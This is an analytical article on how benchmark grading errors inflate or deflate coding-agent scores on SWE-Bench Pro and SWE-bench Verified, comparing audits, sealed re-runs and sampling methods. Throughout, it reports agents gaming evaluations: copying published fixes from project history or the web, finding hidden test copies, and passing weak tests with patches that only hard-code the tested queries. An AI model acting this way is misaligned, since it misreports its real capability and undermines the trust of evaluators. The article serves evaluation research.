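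Luo and colleagues compared successive models on SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 104 of the tasks they compared, and reviewers confirmed that it had exploited a shortcut in 71 of them. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, had no confirmed violations and passed only eight fewer tasks. Claude Fable 5 passed 49 tasks, 36 of them with confirmed violations, and Fable 5.1 still passed 24 of those 36. These comparisons are weaker evidence than re-running the same model, because a newer model may be better at the work. Luo and colleagues also kept each run's original settings, so the newer models may have had less access to the answers.

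The same thing happened in training when the Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, trained a model with and without a monitor that penalised shortcuts. On SWE-Bench Pro, the unmonitored model passed 54.0% of the tasks, including 20.6% using a shortcut. The monitored model passed 50.4%, almost always without one. Counting the shortcut passes as failures would lower the unmonitored model's score by 20.6 points, but the monitored model scored only 3.6 points lower. However, training produced two different models, and the monitored one may have learned more from having to solve tasks without shortcuts.

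Some shortcuts may not help. In the Qwen Team's training data, the average pass rate was 60.0%. Runs in which the agent searched the project history passed 56.6% of the time, but the Qwen Team had already removed later changes from that history, so there was little to find. Runs that retrieved a solution from elsewhere passed 72.3% of the time. These averages are hard to interpret because an agent may be more likely to look for a shortcut when it is stuck.

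The upward error for Opus 4.8 is 55 points or 14, depending on the claim. Under the no-lookup standard, all 55 points are wrong passes, because the agent looked up the answer in those runs. That number is the relevant one for someone who wants to train a model on the runs. If the claim is about how often the agent would succeed on bugs that nobody has fixed, the 14-point fall is much closer to the true error. An evaluator making that claim should report the sealed score and then look for misgraded runs among the sealed ones.

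### What else changes in a sealed re-run

The fall in a sealed re-run isn't a clean measure of what the shortcuts added, because closing off the answers changes other things too.

Restricting web access also prevents legitimate uses, such as reading manuals or the source code of libraries. Adams and colleagues found that blocking GitHub interfered with installing software and reading the code of other projects. They did not want to block the web altogether, partly because some tasks need it and partly because they want to measure the skill of searching for context. If some of Opus 4.8's 14-point drop came from losing access to manuals, the shortcuts added fewer than 14 points.

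The published fix also shows the agent what the hidden tests expect. On the Django task, for example, an agent that copies the fix uses the name `edit_only` and passes, but in a sealed run it may choose another name and fail. Under the instruction standard, that is a wrong failure, which copying the fix had hidden. Cursor's figures can't show how many of the 14 points come from such failures.

Other problems make the fall in the score too small, because a seal can leave some routes to the answer open. Cursor calls its internet block a best-effort control. The block left package registries open, where an agent might find a later release of the same project that includes the fix. Luo and colleagues describe a repair to one SWE-Bench Pro task that blocked the route an agent had used to read protected material. The repair looked successful because replaying the agent's original actions no longer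 worked, but a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the environment, and one of seven new attempts found it. Luo and colleagues recommend running new attempts after every repair, since a replay tests only the known route.

Sealing the environment also doesn't remove fixes that a model memorized in training. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue et al., 2024) reported that 94% of the tasks in the original SWE-bench were older than the training cut-offs of the models being tested. Even a perfectly sealed run can therefore overstate how well a model fixes new bugs.

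Scores also vary between runs. With 731 tasks, the difference between two independent scores around 87% and 73% has a margin of error of about four points. The 14-point fall for Opus 4.8 and the 21-point fall for Composer 2.5 are far outside that margin. Most of the smaller gaps for individual models and effort settings are less clear.

Finally, the sealed and unsealed runs have to use the same harness. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) hid the project history and blocked GitHub. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, higher than the 53.4% Anthropic had reported. This doesn't mean that access to the answers lowers scores, because CAIS also used a different harness. It found that GPT models scored between 4 and 25 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in CAIS's simpler one. Comparing a sealed score with a company's published score can therefore hide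 or exaggerate the effect of sealing.

### Grading the same work with stronger tests

A sealed re-run still uses the benchmark's own tests, so it can't catch faulty code that passes them. Researchers were studying this problem on SWE-bench before copied fixes got much attention.

Aleithan and colleagues examined the 251 passing patches from SWE-Agent with GPT-4, then the top entry on the SWE-bench leaderboard. They called a patch suspicious if the issue text gave away the solution or the tests were weak. They also built a new set of tasks with no leaked solutions and fewer weak tests, and the same agent solved only 0.55% of them. Since the tasks were different, the low score could be due to the cleaner benchmark, harder tasks, or both.

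Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied three agents on SWE-bench Verified, keeping the tasks but changing the tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human programmers edited for the fix, so an agent's patch can break something elsewhere in the project and still pass. They first ran all the project's tests, and 7.8% of the patches that had passed now failed. This lowered the agents' scores by an average of 4.5 points.

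They then had a language model write new tests designed to behave differently on the agent's patch and the reference solution. They found such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not tell for the other 51.

One of the uncertain patches was for a crash in the plotting library Matplotlib when a user saved a figure in a certain format. The agent's patch left out the part that caused the crash, so that part was empty when the figure was reloaded, while the human fix kept it available. It's unclear from the issue text which behaviour the user wanted.

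Wang and colleagues extrapolated from the 22 wrong patches and estimated that 11.0% of all passing patches were wrong and that the scores were 6.4 points too high (the abstract gives 6.2). This estimate counts none of the uncertain patches as wrong. Counting all of them as wrong would raise the 6.4 points to about 18. The lower figure fits the instruction standard better, because the agent did nothing the issue text ruled out. An evaluator who expects the agent to match the project's intended behaviour would choose a higher figure.

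In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to add tests to SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite. In one task, a function had to handle missing data in either of two columns, but the original test checked only data with gaps in both. An agent passed with code that crashed when only one column had gaps. The researchers found weak tests in 26 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those tasks, and 92 (15.7%) failed the new tests.

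They also found that the program that reads the test results often misread them. After correcting it and adding the new tests, they found 345 wrongly passed patches across the two benchmarks, 169 of them on SWE-bench Verified. The corrections changed the rank of 24.4% of entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and 40.9% of those on SWE-bench Lite.

Changes in rank can make the error look larger than it is, because the top entries are often close together. Eleven entries changed rank on SWE-bench Verified, which implies a leaderboard of about 45. The wrong patches average fewer than four per entry, or less than one point. Wang and colleagues' estimate of 6.4 points is far higher, although it covers only three agents. Much of the gap probably comes from how thoroughly each team checked. Yu and colleagues counted a patch as wrong only when a test proved it, so their count is best read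 as a minimum. Wang and colleagues ran every test in the project and extrapolated from a sample they had read by hand.

More recent studies try to write wrong solutions on purpose. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a system that generates plausible but incorrect patches which pass the existing tests, then writes new tests to reject them. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that deliberately wrong patches could pass on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from SWE-Bench Pro V2, the repaired version of the benchmark. One such patch was supposed to rewrite database queries but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

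That 23% is the share of tasks that an agent could exploit, not the share of passes that are wrong. The same project also examined runs by actual agents on a different set of tasks, and 9 of the 384 passing runs on which it reached a verdict (2.3%) were wrong fixes. The two samples aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that agents exploit weak tests much less often than they could.

### Why an audit of passes can only lower a score

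All the studies that strengthen the tests for agents' patches start with patches that passed. Yu and colleagues took the passing patches from the leaderboard, and Wang and colleagues took those of their three agents. Such an audit can turn a pass into a failure but not the reverse, so the corrected score will be the same as the reported one or lower, whatever the agents actually did.

Yu and colleagues found misread test results, an error that could fail correct patches as well as pass wrong ones. But they had excluded the failed patches before they began, so they could find only the mistakes that had helped the agents.

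*SWE-ABS* builds in the restriction by assuming that a correct patch must pass the developers' tests. That assumption is false where the tests reject correct fixes. OpenAI listed such tests among its reasons for creating SWE-bench Verified, and later found many more of them in SWE-bench Verified itself.

Reading trajectories doesn't avoid the problem. Luo and colleagues excluded failed runs from their review. Cursor's auditor read the failed runs too, but it judged whether the agent had retrieved the answer, not whether a failed patch was correct.

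Stronger tests can also create wrong failures. Wang and colleagues calculated that the three agents would lose 17.3 points on average if every patch that behaved differently from the reference solution counted as a failure. That is nearly three times their estimate of the inflation. Most of the extra loss would come from patches like the Matplotlib one, which may have been correct.

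## Estimating how much wrong failures take from a score

Wrong failures are harder to prove than wrong passes. A single faulty patch that passes shows that a test is too weak. But when a patch fails, either the patch or the test could be at fault, and to find out which, someone has to compare the patch with a task description that is often vague. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) lists this as one reason strict tests are hard to detect automatically. Most of what we know about strict tests comes from slow, expensive expert review. Reviewers also tend to count broken tasks instead of wrongly failed runs, and converting that count into lost points takes several more steps.

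### Why graders reject correct work

Many wrong failures happen because the tests depend on something the agent was never told. In one SWE-bench Verified task, a user asks for type hints to appear in the diagrams drawn by pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The maintainers' fix included a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name. As OpenAI points out, the user's request never mentions this function. An agent can make the diagrams work and still fail, because the test file crashes on loading if no function has that name.

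Tests can also require behaviour that the task text leaves out. In another task, a Django form field crashes when someone submits an extremely large year. The tests require the repaired code to return exactly "0-0-0". Aggarwal and Hu note that an agent could reasonably return whatever the user submitted, as the same field already does for other invalid dates. That would stop the crash but fail the test. In a SymPy task, the human-written change fixed three issues in one function. The task text describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three, and OpenAI's models often fixed that one but failed the tests for the other two.

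A task's instructions sometimes contradict its tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a SWE-Bench Pro task from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The instructions specify one space but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions will fail.

Other faults have nothing to do with the wording of the task. Dan and colleagues found several in SWE-Bench Pro:

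- **Missing files.** A test for Teleport, a remote-access tool, needs a program called SoftHSM, which the environment lacked. The test was skipped, and the grader counted the skipped test as a failure.
- **Flaky or unrelated tests.** Sixteen tasks listed an entire test file, such as a file of calendar tests, as the thing to pass. Any unreliable or unrelated test in that file could fail a correct patch.
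- **Harness faults.** In a task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, every correct patch also updates a sample configuration file. The hidden tests came with their own edit to that file, and the grader could not apply it on top of the agent's version. Conflicts like this cost Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight model GLM-5.3 a total of 44 runs.

In benchmarks with stored answers, the answer itself can also be wrong. CORE-Bench Hard asks agents to reproduce the results of published research from the original code and data. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found 15 errors in the benchmark's tasks, including incorrect stored answers, badly formed questions and tasks that no agent could solve. They say these errors were hard to notice earlier because weaker agents rarely got far enough to run into them. They also found 20 tasks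 with shortcuts, so the benchmark had faults that could raise scores as well as faults that could lower them.

A poor harness can lower a score without causing any wrong failures. On the corrected version of CORE-Bench, GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex harness and 51.3% in the benchmark's own. Most of the failures in the benchmark's own harness came from wrong calculations, so the grader was right to fail them. The low score understates what the model can do with better tools, but it is accurate for that model in that harness.

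Failures caused by time and memory limits are harder to classify. If the grader runs out of memory while testing a correct patch, the failure is clearly wrong, but an agent that runs out of time hasn't met the standard, even if it would have finished under a more generous limit. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that computer setup alone can move scores by several percentage points. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, recalibrated its time, processor and memory limits in version 4.0, and fewer agents then ran out of time.

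### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
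|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce details of one particular solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check behaviour that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the 500 in the benchmark. All of them had survived the 2024 screening.

The 59.4% is a poor estimate for the whole benchmark because the audited tasks are a selected hard subset, as *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) also points out. A task whose tests reject most correct work will look hard, so a set of hard tasks will also include broken ones. The 16.4% is a better estimate, but it counts none of the other 362 tasks as broken. It is therefore a minimum, provided that the engineers judged the 82 tasks correctly.

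An earlier estimate was much lower. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, hand-checked 40 of the tasks that none of the top five leaderboard entries had solved and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all the unsolved tasks gave an error rate of about 6% for the whole benchmark. Applying it also to tasks that only one or two of the entries had solved gave about 10%.

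It's surprising that Brand and Denain's rate of 35% was so much lower than OpenAI's 59.4%, because tasks that nobody solves should be broken more often than tasks that one model solves inconsistently. OpenAI's reviewers probably found more because each task had at least six chances to be reported. Brand and Denain deliberately applied a harsh standard, and even counted a task as invalid because the issue mentioned negative hours while the tests also covered negative minutes. They reviewed only 40 tasks, so their rate could plausibly be anything from 22% to 50%, but even 50% is below OpenAI's rate.

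Aggarwal and Hu checked all 500 tasks using two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The models were given the issue text and the tests, but not the project's code or the reference solution. Aggarwal and Hu instructed them to imagine competent developers who had read the issue and predict whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They counted a task as too strict when both models predicted that some of these fixes would fail, which happened for 117 tasks, or 23% of the benchmark.

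They also tested the method on 206 tasks where earlier human reviews or agents' results already suggested an answer. It caught 89% of the tasks known to be too strict and wrongly flagged 4% of those known to be fine. These were mostly clear cases, so the method could be less accurate on borderline tasks. Still, 23% is not far from OpenAI's minimum of 16.4%, especially since some of the tasks o3 solved consistently are probably broken too.

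None of these estimates can show whether scores on SWE-bench Verified are too high or too low. The 138 tasks OpenAI audited were ones that o3 often failed. A test that accepts incomplete work makes its task easier to pass, so OpenAI was less likely to audit that task. Correcting a score with an audit of failures can only raise it, while correcting it with an audit of passes can only lower it.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

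When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious based on their instructions, their tests and the models' attempts. OpenAI then had two groups review the flagged tasks separately.

In one review, AI agents with access to the code and the environment investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each task, formed their own opinions before seeing the filter's analysis, and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%.

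OpenAI puts the faults into four categories. Three of them can make correct work fail:

- The tests are too strict and enforce details that the instructions don't mention.
- The instructions leave out requirements that the hidden tests check and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
- The instructions are misleading and point the agent towards the wrong behaviour.

The fourth category, low-coverage tests, can raise scores instead of lowering them, because these tests don't fully check the requested feature and an incomplete fix can pass. This was the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agent review, and in 9.4% according to the engineers.

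The two reviews disagree mostly about low-coverage tasks, which could produce wrong passes. The engineers found more than twice as many of these as the agent review did. Excluding them, the agent review found faults in 23.3% of the benchmark and the engineers in 24.7%, so the two reviews roughly agree on how many tasks could produce wrong failures.

Even 9.4% may be too low. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which are less useful for finding tests that let bad work through. Neither review looked at the 445 tasks the filter had not flagged. An independent auditor examined 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks chosen at random and reported that lenient tests were the most common problem.

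Another independent auditor checked all of the public tasks and estimated that 15% to 24% are unsolvable. The auditor blamed ambiguous issues and overly narrow tests, some of which require the exact class names the maintainers used. This estimate comes from a brief online comment, so it deserves less weight than OpenAI's audit. But the top of the range is close to the 23% to 25% of tasks in which OpenAI's reviewers found faults that can make correct work fail.

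Aggarwal and Hu counted 258 SWE-Bench Pro tasks (35%) as too strict. They had no tasks from this benchmark that were known to be fine, so they could not measure how often the method is wrong on it.

### How a model can score 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken

According to OpenAI, the best score on the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model could earn at most 70% from sound tasks, so at least 10.3 points of the 80.3% must have come from broken ones.

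| | Agent review | OpenAI's summary | Engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 27.4% | 30% | 34.1% |
| Sound tasks | 72.6% | 70% | 65.9% |
| Minimum from broken tasks, for a score of 80.3% | 7.7 points | 10.3 points | 14.4 points |
| Low-coverage tasks | 4.1% | – | 9.4% |
| Minimum from other broken tasks | 3.6 points | – | 5.0 points |

Even if the model passed every task with low-coverage tests, those tasks can't account for all of these points, so it must also have passed some tasks whose tests were too strict or whose instructions were incomplete or misleading. The true figures are probably higher than these minimums, because no model is likely to solve every sound task. If the model solved 88% of the sound tasks, about 19 points of its score would come from broken ones, so it would have passed more than 60% of the broken tasks.

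A broken task is therefore not the same as an unsolvable one. An agent can pass a broken task in several ways:

- **The tests are too lenient.** An incomplete fix gets through, which is a wrong pass.
- **The agent happens to make the same choice as the maintainers.** Aggarwal and Hu found four tasks whose tests fix an arbitrary detail, such as the order of a list or the wording of an error message. Nearly all of the top agents passed them anyway, presumably because they make the same choices as the programmers who wrote the tests.
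- **The surrounding code gives the answer away.** A detail that is missing from the instructions may follow a pattern used elsewhere in the project. OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to the code for this reason, so that they could tell a reasonable ambiguity from a real gap.
- **The agent does more than the task asks.** In the SymPy task, a thorough agent might notice and fix the other two problems with the same function.
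- **The agent already has the answer.** It may remember the published fix from training, or find it online or in the project history.
- **The fault doesn't affect every run.** A flaky test may pass most of the time, and the conflict in the Flipt task arises only if the agent edits the same file as the hidden tests.

Copying could explain a large part of the 80.3%. Before Cursor blocked access to the published fixes, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%, so at least 17 points must have come from broken tasks if 30% are broken. With access blocked, it scored 73.0%, which lowers that minimum to three points, though it may still have passed many more broken tasks than that.

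The same reasoning applies to an estimate of unsolvable tasks. If 24% of the tasks were truly unsolvable, an agent could score at most 76% without shortcuts or remembered answers, so at least four points of the 80.3% would have to come from them. If only 15% were unsolvable, the cap would be 85%, and an agent could score 80.3% without either.

### From broken tasks to lost points

Three numbers determine how many points wrong failures take from a score:

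**points lost = share of tasks that are broken × share of runs on them that fail × share of those failures where the work is correct**

OpenAI's audits estimate how many tasks are broken, but only among the tasks they examined. How many of those an agent wrongly fails depends on the agent. If the 31 almost impossible tasks that OpenAI saw GPT-5.2 solve are all among the 82 broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the model failed at most 51 of the broken ones. Wrong failures would then lower its score by at most about 10 points, rather than the 16 it would lose if it had wrongly failed all 82. The loss would be smaller if some of its work on those 51 tasks was wrong.

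The third number takes more work to estimate because someone has to examine the failed patches. Aggarwal and Hu did this for the top 30 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. On average, these agents solved 31% of the tasks with overly strict tests and 88% of the others. The gap alone doesn't prove that the tests are unfair, because strict tests could be more common on difficult tasks.

Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests for these tasks, changing only requirements that the issue left open. They kept a new test only if it still failed on the unrepaired code and accepted both the reference solution and every patch they tried that had passed before. They then left out failed patches that had also broken existing features and regraded the remaining 2,186 without running any agent again. Of these, 1,331 (61%) now passed.

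Dividing their totals by 30 shows what happened to an average entry:

| Tasks with overly strict tests | Number of tasks | Points of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Passed anyway | 36 | 7 |
| Failed, and not accepted after loosening | 37 | 7 |
| Failed, but accepted by the loosened tests | 44 | 9 |
| Total | 117 | 23 |

23% of the tasks were too strict, but the average entry lost at most about nine points because of it. Individual entries would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or 7 to 12 points.

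Aggarwal and Hu call these gains an upper bound, because some of the newly accepted patches are probably wrong. For comparison, they had Claude loosen tests that neither of the two models had flagged as too strict, and 29% of the patches that had failed the original tests passed the loosened ones. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of them, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had covered. If the loosened tests wrongly accepted patches at the same rate on the 117 tasks, the average loss would be closer to five points than nine.

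In this study, Claude Opus 5.5 also both judged which tests were too strict and loosened them, so the second step is not an independent check of the first. But the nine points leave out flaky tests, harness faults and any strict tests that the two models missed, so the total loss from wrong failures could be higher.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for training agents. For each suspicious test, coding agents wrote a fix that followed the instructions but differed from the reference solution in the disputed detail, then ran the tests on it. In 963 tasks (43%), the two families of models used in the study agreed that the tests reject a correct fix. This doesn't show how often the tests reject correct fixes in ordinary use, because the agents deliberately wrote fixes that differed from the reference. An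 agent simply trying to solve the task might rarely make the same choice, in which case the strict test would lower its score only slightly.

A more direct method is to draw failed runs at random and check each one. *SWE-Duel* (2026) did this for a competition in which one coding agent writes a hidden test for a bug and another has to repair the bug. In 158 rounds, the repair passed all the other tests but failed the hidden one. Two of the researchers examined a random sample of 50 of these rounds and found 45 real failures, three wrong failures and two they could not classify. The three wrong failures are 6% of the sample, with a 95% interval from 2% to 16%. All three came from two tasks, where the hidden test required a particular type of error or a check that the software treats as optional.

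The average entry on SWE-bench Verified failed about 25% of the tasks, so the nine points in Aggarwal and Hu's study would be about a third of all failed runs. That third is an upper bound, but it is still far more than the 6% in *SWE-Duel*. METR's 3.7% is lower still, but METR asked whether maintainers would accept the failed patches, a stricter standard than resolving the issue.

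## Calculating the net error from a sample of passes and failures

Subtracting one study's figure for wrong failures from another study's figure for wrong passes may not give a reliable net error. For example, on SWE-bench Verified, Wang and colleagues estimated that wrong passes raise scores by 6.4 points, and Aggarwal and Hu's results suggest that wrong failures lower them by five to nine. The difference is between about −3 and +1 points, which makes the errors seem to cancel.

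But the first figure covers three agents and the second covers 30 leaderboard entries. The two teams also treated doubtful patches differently. If the patches that Wang and colleagues could not classify were all wrong, the first figure would be about 18 points and the difference would be between +9 and +13. A trustworthy estimate has to count both kinds of mistake on the same runs, using the same standard.

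### The procedure

1. Write down the standard for a solve.
2. Split the agent's runs into those the grader passed and those it failed, and draw a random sample from each group.
3. Ask reviewers to judge every sampled run against the standard, without telling them its grade.
4. Work out the share of sampled passes that don't meet the standard (*u*) and the share of sampled failures that do (*v*).
5. Weight each share by the size of its group and subtract.

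If *P* is the reported score as a fraction of all runs, then:

**net error = P × u − (1 − P) × v**

The first term is the share of all runs wrongly scored as passes, and the second is the share wrongly scored as failures. The true solve rate is *P* minus the net error.

Sampling passes and failures separately is useful because one group is often small. If an agent scores 90%, a random sample of 100 runs will contain only about ten failures, too few to estimate reliably how many failures are wrong. Evaluators can also oversample the runs they find most doubtful, as long as they weight each group back to its real size. *Back to Basics* (2026) compares two graders for agents that use websites, a set of programmed checks and a model judge. Its human audit covered 120 of 3,759 runs and deliberately included many on which the two graders disagreed. The human reviewer worked from screenshots and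 logs and did not see either grader's verdict.

Having two reviewers helps. For *MemGuard* (2026), a paper on what agents should store in memory, two researchers independently checked 800 verdicts by an automated checker. They agreed on 724 (90.5%) and settled the rest by discussion. Their initial disagreement rate of 9.5% is about as large as the errors that many audits try to measure, so an evaluator should publish this rate along with the net error. Reviewers also need the option to mark a run as undecided. The evaluator can then calculate the net error twice, counting the undecided runs as correct the first time and as wrong the second.

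### A worked example

An agent attempts 1,000 tasks once each, and the grader passes 700 of them. Reviewers judge 100 of the passes and 100 of the failures.

| | Passes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all runs | 70% | 30% |
| Misgraded runs in the sample | 12 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Misgraded runs as a share of all runs | 8.4% | 9.0% |

The net error is 8.4 − 9.0 = −0.6 points, so the estimated true solve rate is 70.6%. Someone who forgot the weights and compared 30 wrong failures with 12 wrong passes would conclude that the score was much too low.

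The standard error of this estimate, where *n₁* is the number of reviewed passes and *n₂* the number of reviewed failures, is:

**√( P² × u(1 − u) ÷ n₁ + (1 − P)² × v(1 − v) ÷ n₂ )**

The standard error here is 2.7 points, which gives a 95% interval for the net error of −5.8 to +4.6 points. This interval is slightly too wide, because the formula assumes that each sample is a small part of its group and the reviewers read a third of the failures. Even after 200 careful reviews, the score could be almost six points too low or nearly five too high. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many reviews.

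### Why runs on the same task have to stay together

The formula also assumes that the reviewed runs are independent. This is true, or nearly true, in the example because each run is on a different task. But many audits include several runs on each task, and scoring errors on the same task tend to occur together. If a hidden test imports a function that the task never mentions, 30 runs on that task may all fail for the same reason. An evaluator who treats them as 30 independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

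In a pilot, *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in simulated software, measured a correlation of 0.48 between repeated runs on the same task, where 0 means that the runs are unrelated and 1 means that they always have the same result. With *m* runs per task and a correlation of *r*, the standard formula for the equivalent number of independent runs is the total number of runs divided by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*. At a correlation of 0.48, 30 runs on each of 30 tasks, or 900 runs in total, are as informative as about 60 independent runs.

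The usual remedy is a bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many resampled versions of the data. To keep runs on the same task together, the evaluator resamples whole tasks:

1. Draw 30 tasks at random from the 30, allowing repeats.
2. Take every run on each drawn task, with its grade and the reviewers' verdict. A task drawn twice counts twice.
3. Recalculate *P*, *u*, *v* and the net error.
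4. Repeat several thousand times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) uses 5,000 draws of this kind. *ClawsBench* first averages the runs on each task and then resamples the averages. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), whose 600 requests are variations on 60 originals, avoids resampling by using a formula for the standard error, with an extra term that grows when variations of the same request get similar scores.

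Some published intervals don't account for this problem. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) resamples individual patches in its bootstrap, although five models attempted the same tasks. A maintainer who dislikes the obvious fix for an issue may reject several models' patches for the same reason, so the reported standard error of 2.7 points is probably too small.

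Tasks can be related to each other too. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that features of a shared codebase may affect all the tasks drawn from it. Resampling whole codebases would account for this, but SWE-bench Verified has only 12, and the paper treats the results as a stress test. *Scientific Agents* (2026) calls this kind of resampling unstable with fewer than eight groups. A sensible compromise is to resample tasks for the main interval and codebases as a check.

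### Datacurve's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In May 2026, Datacurve published one of the few audits that cover both the passes and the failures from the same set of runs. It drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-Bench Pro and ran each agent configuration three times on every task. Datacurve reports nine configurations in one place and ten in another, so there were 810 or 900 runs. A language model read the trajectory and patch from each run and decided whether the agent had solved the task. Because the model judged every run, Datacurve did not need to reweight passes and failures to match their real proportions.

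The judge found 8.5% wrong passes and 24% wrong failures. VentureBeat's wording suggested these were shares of the incorrect and correct solutions, respectively. *When the Ruler Is Wrong, No Measurement Matters* (2026), a commentary on the audit, says explicitly that the grader rejected "24% of correct solutions" and accepted 8.5% of incorrect ones.

The 24% and 8.5% must both be shares of all runs, or very nearly all, because VentureBeat also reported that the grader was wrong on 32% of the runs. If the 24% applied only to correct solutions and the 8.5% only to incorrect ones, the total would be a weighted average of the two and could not exceed 24%. As shares of all runs, they add up to 32.5%. The figures for DeepSWE, Datacurve's own benchmark, add up in the same way: the judge found 0.3% wrong passes and 1.1% wrong failures, and the commentary gives the total disagreement as 1.4%.

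According to the judge, the average net error on SWE-Bench Pro is 8.5 − 24 = −15.5 points, so the scores are too low. (Datacurve's website rounds the figures to 8% and 25%, which would make the gap 17 points.) On the mistaken reading, the gap would depend on the score. An agent with a reported score of 40% would solve about 47% of the tasks, and one with 70% would solve about 91%.

### How far to trust the 15.5 points

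Thirty tasks is a small sample. If all 900 runs were independent, the 95% interval would extend about 3.6 points either way. With the correlation of 0.48 between runs in *ClawsBench*, it would extend about 14 points either way, putting the net error between −29 and −2. With a correlation above roughly 0.6, the interval would include zero. These figures are a rough guide, because *ClawsBench* measured the similarity of run results, not of grading errors. Datacurve published its trajectories and the judge's labels, so anyone could run the proper bootstrap.

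Datacurve also reports that 29 runs failed because of one missing file. If the judge counted all of them as wrong failures, they make up about three of the 24 points, and without them the score would be about 13 points too low. The fault is real and lowers agents' scores, but finding one such task in a sample of 30 is compatible with anything from well under 1% to about 17% of tasks in the whole benchmark having a fault like this.

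Nobody has independently calibrated the judge, as the commentary points out. According to the write-up of *DeepSWE* (2026), a talk by Datacurve engineer Shi, the company later described the figures in a technical report as disagreement between the grader and the judge, which is not the same as an error rate. Some of the disagreements are clearly grader errors. In one task, an agent failed because the tests import a helper function, `parseRpmQfLine`, that the task text never mentions.

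But 24% looks high compared with other audits. OpenAI's reviewers found faults that can make correct work fail in 23% to 25% of the public tasks. If only those tasks produced wrong failures, almost every run on them would have to contain correct work and still fail, yet agents pass many broken tasks. Aggarwal and Hu counted 35%, which would still require wrong failures in about two thirds of the runs on those tasks. Datacurve's 30 tasks may have been worse than average, its runs may have had more missing files and similar faults, or the judge may have accepted patches that deserved to fail.

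Datacurve also has an interest in the outcome, since it sells training data and built DeepSWE as an alternative to SWE-Bench Pro. The near-perfect result for DeepSWE deserves some suspicion. While writing the benchmark, Datacurve ran agents on the tasks, used a language model to flag cases that the grader might misjudge, and had people fix them. This is a good way to improve a grader, but language models were then used both to improve the grader and to check it.

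Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, ran each of DeepSWE's 113 reference solutions through its own grader. All 113 failed at first because Kim's computer lacked software that the harness needs. After Kim fixed this, four still failed, even when run alone. The cause could be faulty tests or software that has changed since Datacurve built the tasks. If those four tasks also fail correct work by agents, they could lower scores by up to 3.5 points, about three times the 1.1% that the judge found. A random sample of 30 tasks has a 29% chance of containing none of the four.

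### One average, very different models

The error rates behind Datacurve's average also differ between models. The judge found wrong failures in 19% to 28% of runs by GPT-5 variants, and improper passes in about 13% of runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. In those passes, the agent typically copied the fix from the project history, which VentureBeat reports GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did.

The denominator is unclear here too. In his talk, Shi said that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 tried to recover the fix 25% and 18% of the time. VentureBeat reports the same numbers as shares of each model's passes, which fits the 13% better. If 13% of runs is 25% of Opus 4.6's passes, the model passed about 52% of its runs. The same calculation gives about 72% for Opus 4.7.

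Suppose a GPT model and a Claude model both score 60%, and the grader wrongly fails 20% of each model's runs. The Claude model also passes 13% of its runs by copying the fix, which the GPT model never does. Under the no-lookup standard, the GPT model's true solve rate is 80% and the Claude model's is 67%. Subtracting an average net error from both scores would leave the models tied, even though their true solve rates differ by 13 points.

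Most of that gap may disappear if the claim is about unfixed bugs, because Opus 4.6's score fell by less than a point in Cursor's sealed re-run.

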